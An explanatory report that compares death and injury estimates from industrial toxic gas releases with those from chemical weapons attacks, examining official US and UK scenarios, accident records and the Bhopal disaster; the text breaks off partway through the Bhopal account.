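# Casualties from Industrial Chemical Releases and from Chemical Weapons Attacks Compared

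## What is being compared, and how a toxic gas release harms people

Could damage to a chemical plant, storage tank or railcar kill as many people as a chemical weapon? Industry makes, stores and transports poisonous gases in bulk. Waterworks disinfect with chlorine, food companies refrigerate with ammonia, and either gas can injure or kill people downwind if it escapes. The worst accident of this kind, at Bhopal, India, in 1984, killed thousands. Published estimates of the deaths a large release could cause elsewhere range from a few to tens of thousands, and much of that range comes from differences in what is counted.

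The comparison now also matters to lawmakers and AI developers, who set thresholds for the help a model might give with chemical weapons. *California SB 53* (2025) counts as catastrophic, among other things, a risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company has also committed to keep filters, access controls and security measures in place once a model reaches its thresholds for these weapons, whatever competitors do. These measures all concern somebody making or releasing a weapon, but a release from a damaged facility could do similar harm without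 anyone having to synthesise anything.

### Two classes of chemical that overlap

A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous substance that companies make, store or move in bulk for ordinary commercial use. A chemical warfare agent, such as sarin or sulphur mustard, is a substance developed or used as a weapon because it is poisonous. *Overview of Chemical-Warfare Agents* (Madsen, 2023), an article in a medical reference work, makes nearly the same distinction but ties warfare agents more narrowly to governments and wartime.

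The toxicity and production thresholds that define a toxic industrial chemical are a matter of convention. NATO requires that the chemical be more toxic than ammonia and that industry produce more than 30 tons of it a year, according to USAMRICD's *Medical Management of Chemical Casualties Handbook* (2007), a US Army manual. Read strictly, that excludes ammonia itself. The US disaster agency FEMA is less strict. Its *Toxic Industrial Chemical* includes ammonia among the inhalation hazards, along with chlorine and methyl isocyanate, the substance that escaped at Bhopal. The wider definition suits a comparison of casualties better because ammonia is common and lethal at high concentrations.

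Military planners sort chemical agents into four groups by what they do to the body. Nerve agents, such as sarin and VX, block an enzyme the nervous system needs, so muscles and glands become overactive and breathing can fail. Blister agents, such as mustard, burn the skin, eyes and airways. Choking agents injure the lungs, which may fill with fluid. Blood agents stop cells from using oxygen. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons*, a 2013 briefing for the US Congress, explains that modern militaries have mostly concentrated on nerve and blister agents. Several choking and blood agents, by contrast, are everyday industrial materials.

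The classes overlap, and some of the best-known chemicals are in both. Chlorine and phosgene are industrial chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, gives both as examples of choking agents in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. Hydrogen cyanide is also in both classes. FEMA's industrial list includes the military code letters for phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

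The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose the treaty permits, in a quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. It still becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it in war, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. A tonne of chlorine has the same effect on the lungs whether it leaks from a waterworks or soldiers release it at a trench. The historical record of "chemical weapons attacks" includes attacks with industrial chemicals, and the death tolls from those attacks are weak evidence of what sarin would have done.

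### Poison per gram against tonnes in the tank

Warfare agents are much more poisonous per gram than industrial chemicals, but industrial chemicals exist in much larger amounts. Most disagreement about which could kill more people starts from these two facts.

*News & Terrorism* (2004), a National Academies fact sheet written with the US Department of Homeland Security, lists the concentrations of several gases that kill half of a group of laboratory rats in an hour. It gives 36 parts per million for sarin, 293 for chlorine and 16,000 for ammonia. The order is right, but the ratios are unreliable. Sarin is far more than eight times as toxic as chlorine, and its figure looks much too high for an hour's exposure. The OPCW notes that a few milligrams of the most potent nerve agents, the V-series, which includes VX, are enough to kill a person.

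Industry, however, has the advantage in quantity. German forces released around 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, in the attack that began modern chemical warfare, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* from EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. A single railcar that ruptured in West Virginia in August 2016 held nearly 180,000 pounds of chlorine, according to FEMA's *Key Planning Factors and Considerations* (2022). That is about 82 tonnes, or half the amount released near Ypres. The Congressional Research Service puts US production of chlorine for water treatment alone at roughly a billion pounds a year, nearly three thousand times the Ypres release, though no single site holds more than a small fraction of it.

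The number of deaths from a toxic gas release depends on how much gas reaches people's lungs, and for how long. Dividing the weight of gas in a tank by the lethal dose greatly overstates how many people it could kill, because nearly all of the escaping gas goes where nobody breathes it. Milligrams of VX can kill one person, yet the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that killing half the people in an area of 100 square kilometres would take tons of it, even with uniform and efficient spreading. Most of the chlorine in a release is lost in the same way, and chlorine is much less toxic than VX.

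### Concentration, time, distance and shelter

Harm from a given chemical depends on its concentration in the air, the length of the exposure and the route into the body. Most industrial gases that could cause mass casualties are inhaled and injure the nose, throat and lungs. Light exposure causes coughing, stinging eyes and a tight chest, while heavy exposure can cause swelling of the lungs and respiratory failure. After moderate exposure, lung damage may not appear for up to 48 hours, which is one reason early counts of the injured tend to be unreliable.

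Differences in treatment partly offset the difference in toxicity between the classes. Doctors have antidotes for cyanide and for nerve agents, though those for nerve agents must be given in time. Chlorine and phosgene have no antidote, so doctors treat patients with oxygen, rest and a ventilator.

Toxicologists often express an inhaled dose as concentration multiplied by time, in milligram-minutes per cubic metre. The LCt50 is the dose that would kill half of those who receive it. The limit in NATO's definition, 100,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre, could mean 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre for 50 minutes, or 5,000 for 20 minutes. By this measure, someone who leaves the cloud in half the time receives half the dose.

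The rule is only an approximation. With many irritant gases concentration matters more than time, and a better measure raises concentration to a power before multiplying:

toxic load = Cⁿ × t

Here C is the concentration, t is the time and n is a number found by experiment, usually above 1. If n is 2, a person can breathe gas at half the concentration for four times as long before suffering the same harm, rather than twice as long as the simple product implies. Breathing concentrated gas briefly can therefore be worse than breathing dilute gas for a long time, even when the person inhales the same total amount.

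This makes dilution very important. Outdoors, a cloud travels roughly with the wind and mixes with clean air as it goes, so concentrations are highest at the source and fall with distance. The National Academies describe lethal or life-threatening effects near the source and severe to moderate symptoms further out. Suppose a cloud can kill people up to 1 kilometre away and cause symptoms up to 5 kilometres away (invented figures). If the two zones have the same shape, the symptom zone covers 25 times the area of the lethal zone. If people are also spread evenly, 96% of those the cloud could make ill are outside the lethal zone. Any estimate that counts everyone in the symptom zone as a potential death will therefore be too high by a large factor.

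Buildings cut the dose further because outside air leaks in slowly. If a house's air changes once every two hours and a cloud takes 20 minutes to pass, the people inside receive about 8% of the dose just outside during that time. Once the cloud has gone, they should open the windows, because the gas that got in leaks out just as slowly. The usual advice is therefore to go indoors, close windows and vents, and turn off fans and air conditioning. Leaving while the cloud is overhead can be worse than staying inside, but evacuation also works when there is enough warning. In the West Virginia release, the whole load escaped over two and a half hours. Officials ordered nearly two thousand households within five miles to leave, and workers at neighbouring plants sheltered indoors. FEMA credits advance planning with protecting the residents. A calculation that assumes everyone stays outdoors throughout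 a release is therefore unrealistic.

### Five counts that people confuse

Estimates and news reports give at least five different numbers for a toxic release, and these can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a factory tank leaks for half an hour on a weekday afternoon, and the wind carries the gas over one side of a town.

| Count | People | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Living nearby | 60,000 | Everyone within the greatest distance the gas might reach, in every direction |
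| Exposed | 3,000 | Those who breathed in some of the gas |
| Seeking care | 700 | 550 people with symptoms, and 150 who were worried but never in the cloud |
| Admitted to hospital | 60 | Those whom doctors kept in for treatment |
| Killed | 4 | Three hospital patients, and one person who died before help came |

All five numbers are correct, and the largest is 15,000 times the smallest. Some of the people who sought care had not been exposed, and one of the dead never became a patient, so the smaller groups do not always fall entirely within the larger ones.

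The first count, the population at risk, is the one most often mistaken for something else. In 1998 two American campaign groups reported that more than 41 million people in the United States lived "within range of a toxic cloud" from a facility in their own postal district. The Congressional Research Service's 2006 briefing, *Chemical Facility Security*, repeats the figure, which is a total for districts across the country. A single accident could reach only a small fraction of those people, and the wind would carry the gas away from most of that fraction.

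Strictly, exposure means that the body has absorbed some of the chemical. Nobody measures absorption in thousands of residents after an accident, so the published number of people exposed is usually an estimate of how many were inside the cloud. Some of them will have noticed only a smell.

Real events show the same steep drop between the later counts. In September 1976, a crew of 120 picked grapes in a California vineyard too soon after spraying and absorbed pesticide through the skin. FEMA records that 118 fell ill, 85 received medical attention and three were hospitalized. In an Illinois school in 2002, chicken contaminated with ammonia sickened 157 people. Ambulances took 44 of them to emergency departments, and the hospitals admitted none. Neither case involved a gas cloud, so the proportions do not apply to one, but in both, a headline giving the number "poisoned" would have been accurate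 but a poor guide to how badly people were hurt.

The word "casualty" adds to the problem because it covers both the killed and the injured. The invented town has 551 casualties if every exposed person who sought care counts as injured, but 61 if only hospital patients do. The share of casualties who die also varies greatly by chemical. Mustard agents caused more casualties than any other type of chemical weapon in the First World War, but fewer than 5% of them died.

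Even careful sources label casualties differently. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and both the National Academies and the Congressional Research Service report 12 deaths. The National Academies also reports more than 5,000 people "injured", while the Congressional Research Service reports that more than 5,000 went to hospital "with some degree of injury", which could include people whom doctors examined and sent home. A comparison with an industrial accident could use either figure, but only the 12 deaths are comparable to the accident's death toll.

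## The case that an industrial release can match or exceed a chemical weapon

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some American officials and security researchers argued that the most dangerous chemical weapons in the country were its own commercial chemical tanks. The fullest statement of this view is *Chemical Attack on America* (2005), the record of a hearing held that April by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Stephen Flynn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked the senators why anyone would make a chemical weapon and smuggle it into the country when industry already kept "prepositioned weapons" there. Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, called toxic industrial chemicals the greatest single terrorist danger the country faced. Susan Collins, who chaired the hearing, thought an attack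 could kill more people than September 11 had.

The argument has four parts. Industry holds toxic gas in very large amounts. Many of the sites are close to towns and cities. The chemicals already exist, so nobody has to produce them, which is the step where would-be makers of chemical weapons usually fail. Finally, a release from an ordinary plant in Bhopal has already killed thousands of people.

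In its strongest form, the argument requires only that some industrial release could kill as many people as a chemical weapon. A long record of small accidents therefore does not refute it.

### How well the evidence supports each part

The evidence on the size of chemical stocks is solid. US facilities that hold large amounts of listed chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a worst-case release scenario, which covers the contents of a single process. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 70% of these facilities hold more than the scenario covers, and roughly 10% hold over ten times as much. The official worst case can therefore be too low. But the argument also depends on a large part of a stock escaping and reaching people.

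Nobody disputes that people live near these facilities, either. In *Homeland Security*, testimony to the same hearing for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Stephenson (2005) reported that 123 facilities each had more than a million people in range of a worst-case cloud. EPA and the Department of Homeland Security both told GAO that such scenarios overstate the consequences, and Stephenson said no specific data existed on what a successful attack on a chemical facility would do. The testimony therefore supports the claim that many people live within range, but how many of them would be killed is a matter of assumption.

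The best source for the claim that attackers do not need to make a chemical agent is a 1999 GAO study, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. Scientific, intelligence and police experts told GAO that using an industrial chemical such as chlorine takes no sophisticated knowledge, while causing mass casualties with some other chemicals and most biological agents takes a relatively high degree of knowledge. This is good evidence about the skill required, but it does not show that an unskilled attempt would kill thousands. The same study found that less sophisticated attackers who made their own weapon would be less likely to cause mass casualties. The highest death estimates assume a total or worst-case release, which is a much stronger condition than someone using chlorine.

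The remaining support for this case is the precedent of Bhopal. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, told the senators that the 43 tons of gas released there would fit in one rail car. Merritt considered the death toll extraordinary, but not the accident itself. *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, also uses Bhopal to illustrate what a cloud of industrial gas can do. Bhopal proves that thousands of deaths are possible, but it doesn't establish whether other gases could kill as many people elsewhere. Merritt's own testimony includes a much less deadly release. About 60 tons of chlorine had escaped from a rail car in Graniteville, South Carolina, that January, killing ten people by Merritt's count. That was more gas than at Bhopal, yet about 300 times as many people died in Bhopal's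 first few hours. Merritt attributed the low toll to Graniteville's sparse population, which must be part of the explanation, but methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal, is also considerably more toxic than chlorine.

### What the government's planners assumed

None of this gives a number of deaths. The best-known official figures come from 15 planning scenarios that the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, issued in July 2004 so that federal, state and local agencies could prepare for the same emergencies. Four involve chemicals. The figures below combine the Congressional Research Service's account with Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions*, a table of all 15.

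| Scenario | Deaths | Other casualties | People evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine tank | 17,500 | 10,000 severe injuries, 100,000 hospitalisations | Up to 70,000 |
| Sarin in buildings | 6,000 | 350 injuries downwind | Unknown |
| Petroleum facility | 350 | 1,000 hospitalisations | Up to 700,000 |
| Blister agent in a stadium | 150 | 70,000 hospitalisations | More than 100,000 |

The government's planners thus estimated almost three times as many deaths from chlorine as from sarin, and more than a hundred times as many as from the blister agent. Among all 15 scenarios, only an influenza pandemic has a higher stated death toll, at 87,000, though the nuclear bomb entry gives no death toll, only evacuees and economic damage. The anthrax attack comes to 13,000 deaths and injuries combined. This is the best official support for the view that industrial chemicals are the greater danger,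 because one body put a warfare agent and an industrial gas on the same list for the same purpose.

The planners estimated 6,000 deaths in their sarin scenario, 500 times the 12 in the Tokyo subway attack, so they did not reach that ranking by understating the danger of sarin. Even under the later, lower Homeland Security estimate of fewer than 10,000 deaths at the worst US facility, a release could kill more people than the sarin scenario.

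Each row describes one invented event whose size the planners chose, which weakens the comparison. A different number of buildings would have given a different toll for sarin, so the ratio of three reflects the planners' choices at least as much as the properties of the two chemicals. The petroleum scenario, which the planners filed under "Toxic Industrial Chemicals", has 350 deaths. The two industrial scenarios differ by a factor of 50, far more than chlorine differs from sarin. Sarin falls between them, so on these figures, whether the industrial release or the sarin attack kills more depends on which industrial scenario is used.

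The sarin scenario has 40 times as many deaths as the blister agent scenario, but the blister agent scenario has 11 times as many total casualties, because nearly all the sarin casualties die and almost none of those in the stadium do. The chlorine scenario has the most deaths and the most total casualties, and about one in seven of its casualties die. Brookings lists 100,000 people as hospitalised, but the Congressional Research Service calls them "additional casualties", which could include many who did not need hospital care.

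The planners' figure of 17,500 deaths was for a large chlorine release at an industrial facility. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, later gave the same number as the possible toll of a major chlorine spill from a railcar, which is usually a smaller source of gas.

### The Army's 2.4 million

A much larger estimate comes from a draft analysis of the medical consequences of various attacks, which the office of the Army Surgeon General wrote in October 2001. A newspaper obtained a copy, and The Washington Post's *U.S. chemical plants vulnerable* (2002) reported that an attack on a toxic chemical plant in a densely populated area could kill or injure as many as 2.4 million people, about twice the government's earlier worst-case estimates. A middle-range estimate was 903,400.

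Within about two months, the Surgeon General's office explained that the 2.4 million were people who "might request medical treatment". The figure also assumed the total release of a large plant's chemicals, a dense population and weather that maximised exposure. The trade magazine *Chemical Week* headlined its story "Army Recants Attack Estimates", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targets for Terrorists* records that the Army later rescinded the report. According to Stephenson, the office had presented the figure at an informal meeting of several agencies, based it on "generic estimates", and included people with minor irritation and people who were merely concerned.

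The 2.4 million figure counts people seeking care and does not imply a particular number of deaths. At the Tokyo attack's ratio of deaths to people who went to hospital, it would mean fewer than 6,000 deaths, though the chemical, doses and setting would all be different. The figure is useful for planning how many people might arrive at hospitals in a disaster.

The middle-range number, 903,400, cannot be used to settle the comparison either. The Post described it as covering "a chemical weapons attack or explosion of a toxic chemical manufacturing plant", without separating the two.

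The correction had little effect. Three years later, at the 2005 hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman said the Army Surgeon General had found that 2.4 million people could be "killed or injured". Stephenson's written statement to the same hearing gave the correct explanation.

### A ranking by powers of ten

Stephenson also cited a 2002 Brookings Institution report that ranked an attack on toxic chemical plants behind only biological and atomic attacks in possible fatalities. In *Assessing the State of Homeland Security*, O'Hanlon (2005) gave a Senate subcommittee a similar ranking with estimated deaths, drawn partly from the 2003 edition of the Brookings book. An efficient biological attack could kill 1,000,000 people, an atomic bomb in a US city 100,000, an attack on a nuclear or toxic chemical plant 10,000, and a "relatively inefficient" biological or chemical attack in a crowded place 1,000.

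O'Hanlon's ranking puts deaths from an attack on a plant at ten times those from a chemical weapon, but the upper entries are clearly only orders of magnitude, each a tenth of the one above. The categories also fit this comparison poorly, because they group chemical plants with nuclear plants and chemical weapons with biological ones. More seriously, the ranking compares a successful attack on a plant with an inefficient chemical attack and lists no efficient one, so much of the result follows from the choice of scenarios. O'Hanlon also judged the plant attack less likely than the inefficient chemical attack ("very low" against "low"), which people leave out when they quote only the order of fatalities.

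Falkenrath offered a similar ranking in January 2005, which Stephenson summarised for the senators. In Falkenrath's view, only improvised nuclear devices, certain acts of bioterrorism and the collapse of large occupied buildings rivalled toxic industrial chemicals in their potential for mass casualties. The list includes no nerve or blister agents. Falkenrath had seen the government's analysis from the inside, so his judgement deserves some weight, but it comes with no death toll that anyone could check.

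### 100,000 deaths in Washington

The highest estimate of deaths is up to 100,000, from a hypothetical attack on one chlorine rail car. The mayor of Washington cited studies with this figure in February 2005 when signing a law that banned hazardous rail shipments in the city, according to a news report reposted by BLET, a rail workers' union. The railway sued, with the Justice Department's support. That May, a federal appeals court kept the city from enforcing the ban, The Washington Times (2005) reported.

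The figure of 100,000 deaths came from Jay Boris, a scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who modelled how gas would spread through the city. According to a Washington Post column by the journalist Sally Quinn, this was his worst case, for a big outdoor event with 500,000 people. For an attack at rush hour, he estimated 17,000 deaths. The higher estimate, which entered the debate, is nearly six times the other and requires one in five people at the event to die.

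Another report that BLET reposted puts the worst case at 100 deaths a second and 100,000 deaths in half an hour. An average of 100 a second would mean 180,000 deaths in half an hour, so the first figure must be a peak rate or a round number chosen for effect.

Boris's figure began as a count of deaths, but as it spread, people cited it as a count of deaths and injuries combined. A motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2006) cited the laboratory for up to 100,000 people "killed or injured", and the Center for American Progress wrote of "serious injuries or deaths". The Army's number changed in the opposite direction, from a count of people seeking treatment to one of people killed or injured. A reader who saw both figures in 2006 would have thought they measured roughly the same thing.

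Boris's rush-hour estimate is close to the planners' 17,500 for a chlorine tank. The agreement between the two models is only weak corroboration, because nobody has observed such an event, but it suggests that the planners' figure was not a wild outlier among official worst cases of the time. The 100,000 is harder to compare with the planners' 6,000 deaths from sarin, because it is for a crowd of half a million people in the open, while the sarin figure is for the occupants of a few buildings. Much of the difference comes from the number of people present.

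## The case that most releases would kill far fewer

Most chemical facilities could not cause tens of thousands of deaths, even in the worst case. James Belke of the EPA analysed the plans that about 15,000 US facilities had filed by September 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the median worst case had 1,500 people within range for a toxic chemical and 15 for a flammable one. The Justice Department found more than 7,000 facilities with over 1,000 people in range of a worst-case toxic release, but fewer than 1,700 with that many in range of a less extreme accident.

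The last section's argument still holds, because it depends on only a few very dangerous sites. Sceptics must therefore also show that officials and the press exaggerated the harm the worst sites could cause. Their best evidence is that the Department of Homeland Security sharply cut its own estimates between 2004 and 2005.

### How Homeland Security lowered its estimate

The EPA's worst-case scenarios count everyone in a circle around a facility. By that count, 123 facilities had more than a million people in range. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security reworked the EPA's data to decide which sites to inspect first. It assumed that the gas would move with the prevailing wind, so it counted only people in a wedge of land downwind. Under this method, only two facilities threatened at least a million people. The department chose 360 facilities for early attention.

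Counting people in a wedge rather than the whole circle greatly reduces the total. If the wedge is a sixth of the circle and people are spread evenly (invented figures), a site needs six million people in its circle to have a million in the wedge. But the 2004 exercise used one assumption more pessimistic than those in the EPA's scenarios, which was that all the chemicals at a facility escaped at once rather than the contents of a single process. The Congressional Research Service describes the results as potential fatalities, but the million is a count of people downwind. The exercise was a way of ranking sites, and a crude count is good enough for that.

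The much lower figure dates from a hearing on 15 June 2005, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks on America's Chemical Plants* (2006). Christopher Cox, the committee's chairman, mentioned media reports of hundreds of thousands and even millions of casualties, and asked how many people would die at the most vulnerable facility in the country. Robert Stephan, the department's assistant secretary for infrastructure protection, said the department's best estimate was "under 10,000 potential fatalities" and fewer than 40,000 people with some effect, ranging from nearly dying to "a minor skin blemish".

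Representative Loretta Sanchez asked why this was so far below the EPA's numbers. "Those are not casualty figures," Stephan replied. He said the EPA was counting for safety planners, who need a rescue plan for everybody in the circle because they cannot know in advance which way the wind will blow. The department's model included wind direction, wind speed and other weather.

If the worst facility would affect fewer than 40,000 people, no facility puts a million at risk. The official count of facilities that do had gone from 123 to two to none in about two years, and there is no sign that the facilities themselves had changed much. Stephan also agreed that some plants could be destroyed without any toxic effect beyond the fence. Dan Lungren, who chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, concluded that the risk from the dangerous sites was not necessarily very different from that at large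 office buildings, stadiums and shopping malls.

### How far to trust the lower figure

Stephan's estimate deserves more weight than the 2004 count because it is an estimate of deaths, but it is hard to check. In the exchange with Cox and Sanchez, Stephan did not say how much gas was released in the model or how many people were assumed to be indoors, and either assumption could change the estimate severalfold. Lungren referred to a briefing for members the day before and said that the open session could not go into much detail.

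The department's figures from that day are also not entirely consistent. Stephan's written statement describes the highest-consequence sites as ones that could affect more than 50,000 people, which is more than the maximum Stephan gave aloud for the single worst site. The written statement probably used the older ranking. That morning, in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Is the Federal Government Doing Enough to Secure Chemical Facilities* (2005), Senator Susan Collins said that the department's method still identified some 3,400 facilities that could affect more than a thousand people. That is about half of the Justice Department's 7,000. The department's method removed nearly all of the million-person cases but left thousands of smaller ones.

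Lungren told the House hearing that, in GAO's view, even the department's numbers generally overstated the consequences of an attack. If that applies to Stephan's estimate, the real ceiling is lower than 10,000. But GAO testified before Stephan gave the new figures in public, so it may have been criticizing the 2004 exercise.

Taken at face value, "under 10,000" means that a release at any real American facility would kill fewer people than the 17,500 in the government's chlorine planning scenario, which was then less than a year old. The toll could still reach thousands, and could even exceed the 6,000 deaths in the planners' sarin scenario. Not all officials have toned down their language since. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) still warned of "impacts equal to a nuclear explosion".

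### Five years without a death outside the fence

The accident record gives the sceptics a different kind of support, since it needs no model. Researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania studied the accident histories that 14,500 US facilities had sent to the EPA, covering June 1994 to June 1999. The Congressional Research Service summarises the results:

| | Workers | Other people |
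|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 33 | 0 |
| Injuries | 1,897 | 141 |
| Evacuated or sheltering | Not stated | More than 200,000 |

In all, 1,145 facilities, fewer than one in ten, reported 1,913 accidents. About half of the accidents injured a worker. For every outsider who was hurt, roughly 1,400 residents left their homes or stayed indoors as a precaution. Some of those precautions may be why so few outsiders were hurt, but a chemical accident usually meant disruption for the neighbours and injury for the staff.

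Facilities that handled large amounts of many different chemicals also had much higher accident rates than the others, and for the very largest manufacturers the chance of having had at least one accident was close to 100%. None of those accidents killed anybody off site, which suggests that even at the plants with the most to release, accidents rarely cause mass deaths in the surrounding area.

These were accidents of every size, most of them presumably small, and a short record of small accidents is very weak evidence about rare large ones. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 kills 1,000 people outside the plant and the rest kill no one there (invented figures). At the rate in the Wharton data, such a disaster would happen about once every 26 years. A record of 1,913 accidents would then have an 83% chance of containing no such disaster, and so no off-site deaths, even though the long-run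 average would be one death for every ten accidents.

None of the 1,913 accidents caused off-site deaths, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, even about much smaller events. By a standard statistical rule, it shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one accident in 640 causes such deaths. That would still allow one such accident every 20 months.

The data also cover only fixed facilities, so a rail accident like Graniteville would not appear. Only facilities that filed plans reported their histories, so a plant that closed for good after a terrible accident in, say, 1996 might be missing. The Wharton figures are good evidence about what normally happens when something goes wrong at a chemical plant, but poor evidence about Stephan's question of what would happen at the worst plant if nearly everything went wrong.

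### The National Academies' middle position

A longer record does contain disasters, and a committee of the US National Academies used it to take a position between the modellers and the five-year record. The National Research Council's *Realistic Chemical Incident Scenarios* (2006), a chapter from the committee's book on terrorism and the chemical industry, notes that casualty estimates for an attack vary widely and have been controversial. The committee worried that critics would dismiss its conclusions if they thought the underlying modelling was flawed, so it took its casualty figures from past accidents, as "existence proof" that consequences of that size can occur. There had been too few attacks on chemical plants to use those instead.

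This method is cautious. The committee declined to rely on the models, but it stopped short of finding them wrong and did not propose a better one.

The committee's hypothetical event caused more than 1,000 deaths and 22,000 injuries. About one casualty in twenty died, compared with one in seven in the chlorine planning scenario. The injuries varied widely in severity, and some deaths had causes other than poisoning. The committee thought that this many patients would overwhelm the hospitals of all but the largest cities.

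Such a toll requires what the committee called an "adverse convergence of circumstances". The release must be large, and several other conditions must be unfavourable at the same time. If any of these goes well, the toll may be much lower. This makes the event rare. For example, if four independent conditions are each unfavourable one time in five (invented figures), all four are unfavourable together one time in 625. Real conditions are not fully independent, so the true odds could be better or worse. The committee gave no probability and said only that the potential was low but not zero, and that it depended heavily on the site.

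The committee also refused to treat its figures as a minimum or a maximum. Many similar accidents have hurt far fewer people, while a deliberate attack might hurt more.

The committee discarded every scenario that fell short of "catastrophic", which the government defined as large numbers of people hurt or displaced, possibly tens of thousands. Its figure of 1,000 deaths is therefore higher than a typical release, or even a typical bad one, would cause. Even so, it is less than a tenth of the deaths in the chlorine planning scenario. It is also well below the planners' 6,000 deaths from sarin, but more than 80 times the death toll of the Tokyo subway attack.

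That makes the committee's figure the most useful American estimate for anyone who wants a serious but defensible number. Its weakness is that major accidents are rare, so an estimate for all of them has to be based on a few disasters in particular places.

### How the British government scores the two

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the latest edition, published in July 2026, puts industrial accidents and chemical attacks on the same scale, which the American documents mostly don't. Officials score each entry as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK government, defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

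The bands and scores in the table below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The attack entries cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. "Casualties" means people who fall ill or are injured, including harm to mental health.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Entries with this score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Neither |
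| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Smaller-scale CBRN attacks |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Toxic release from an industrial site; medium-scale CBRN attacks |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Neither |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Larger-scale CBRN attacks |

The toxic release had the same score in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*. The 2026 guide identifies the three attacks in its matrix, but not the toxic release. It now rates the attacks limited, significant and catastrophic, so the middle score has risen by one level.

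The British government's overall scores for a bad industrial release and a large chemical attack combine seven kinds of harm, including economic damage, disruption to services and effects on international relations. The scores therefore don't show that the government expects the release to kill between 41 and 200 people, or the attack to kill more than 1,000. A release that killed 300 people but did little damage to the economy or to diplomacy could still be rated moderate. An attack that killed fewer could score higher because of public outrage and the strain on the police and armed forces.

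The attack entries are also averages over several scenarios, and the top one may be rated catastrophic because of weapons other than chemical ones. *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the register, uses "catastrophic" for a large biological attack and a nuclear event, but describes chemical attacks as causing "potentially large numbers of casualties and fatalities". This suggests, but does not prove, that officials place a chemical attack nearer the middle of the range, where the industrial release also is. The register is therefore better evidence that the two can be similar in size than that one is far worse.

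The register supports the sceptics more clearly on likelihood. In 2025 the government put the chance of its toxic release scenario at less than 0.2% over five years. If that is right, a single five-year record would almost certainly not include even an event of this moderate size, which is another reason not to read much into Wharton's figure of zero.

The Cabinet Office's *Accidental large toxic chemical release from an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site* assumes a large industrial complex or bulk store near a town or city, and says responders should be equipped for mass fatalities without warning. (COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, the regulations that govern such sites.) A larger release appears only as a variation, with "similar impacts but on a larger scale" and no separate score. Officials exclude highly unlikely extremes before they score anything, so a moderate rating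 can't show that a British release would never kill thousands. Stephan was asked about the worst facility in the country, a question the British scenario was not meant to answer.

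## What Bhopal shows, and how its dead were counted

Almost all the evidence that an industrial gas release can kill thousands of people outside a plant comes from Bhopal. Carolyn Merritt and NTI both relied on it for their warnings, and its death toll is still disputed more than forty years later.

Union Carbide India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, opened a pesticide factory in Bhopal in 1969 and began making methyl isocyanate there in 1980. The city had zoned the site for light industry and commerce, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), and crowded, poor neighbourhoods lay beside it. About 830,000 people lived in Bhopal by 1984.

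The most detailed account of what followed is *Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak*, a technical report by Dwivedi, Prabhakar and Jain for the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body. Water entered a storage tank and started a runaway reaction. Soon after midnight on 3 December 1984, the pressure in the tank went off the scale, and gas poured out for two to three hours. The ICMR puts the release at about 40 tons. Other figures range from 24 tonnes, in Amnesty International's *30 Years Is Too Long… to Get Justice* (2014), to the 43 tons that Merritt gave the senators. They differ partly because some include only methyl isocyanate and others include everything that left the tank.

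Methyl isocyanate is harmful in very small amounts. The workplace limit is 0.02 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. In the only experiment on people, four volunteers breathed it for one to five minutes and found 21 parts per million unbearable. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* cites a model in which concentrations in the worst-hit zones exceeded 25 parts per million. That figure is approximate at best. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* calls the models of the Bhopal cloud very imprecise because local weather data were lacking.

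At the railway station, about a kilometre from the factory, 21 people died within an hour and 200 lay unconscious. Six hours after the leak, rescuers had found 73 residents of the nearby railway colony dead.

### Warning, shelter and medical advice

Hardly anybody outside the factory received a useful warning. Staff sounded the public siren briefly, then switched it off, because company procedure was to avoid alarming the neighbours over small leaks. They sounded it at length only after the gas had stopped escaping. When the police telephoned the plant, staff told them twice that everything was fine. The company had never told residents that a leak was possible or what to do if one happened.

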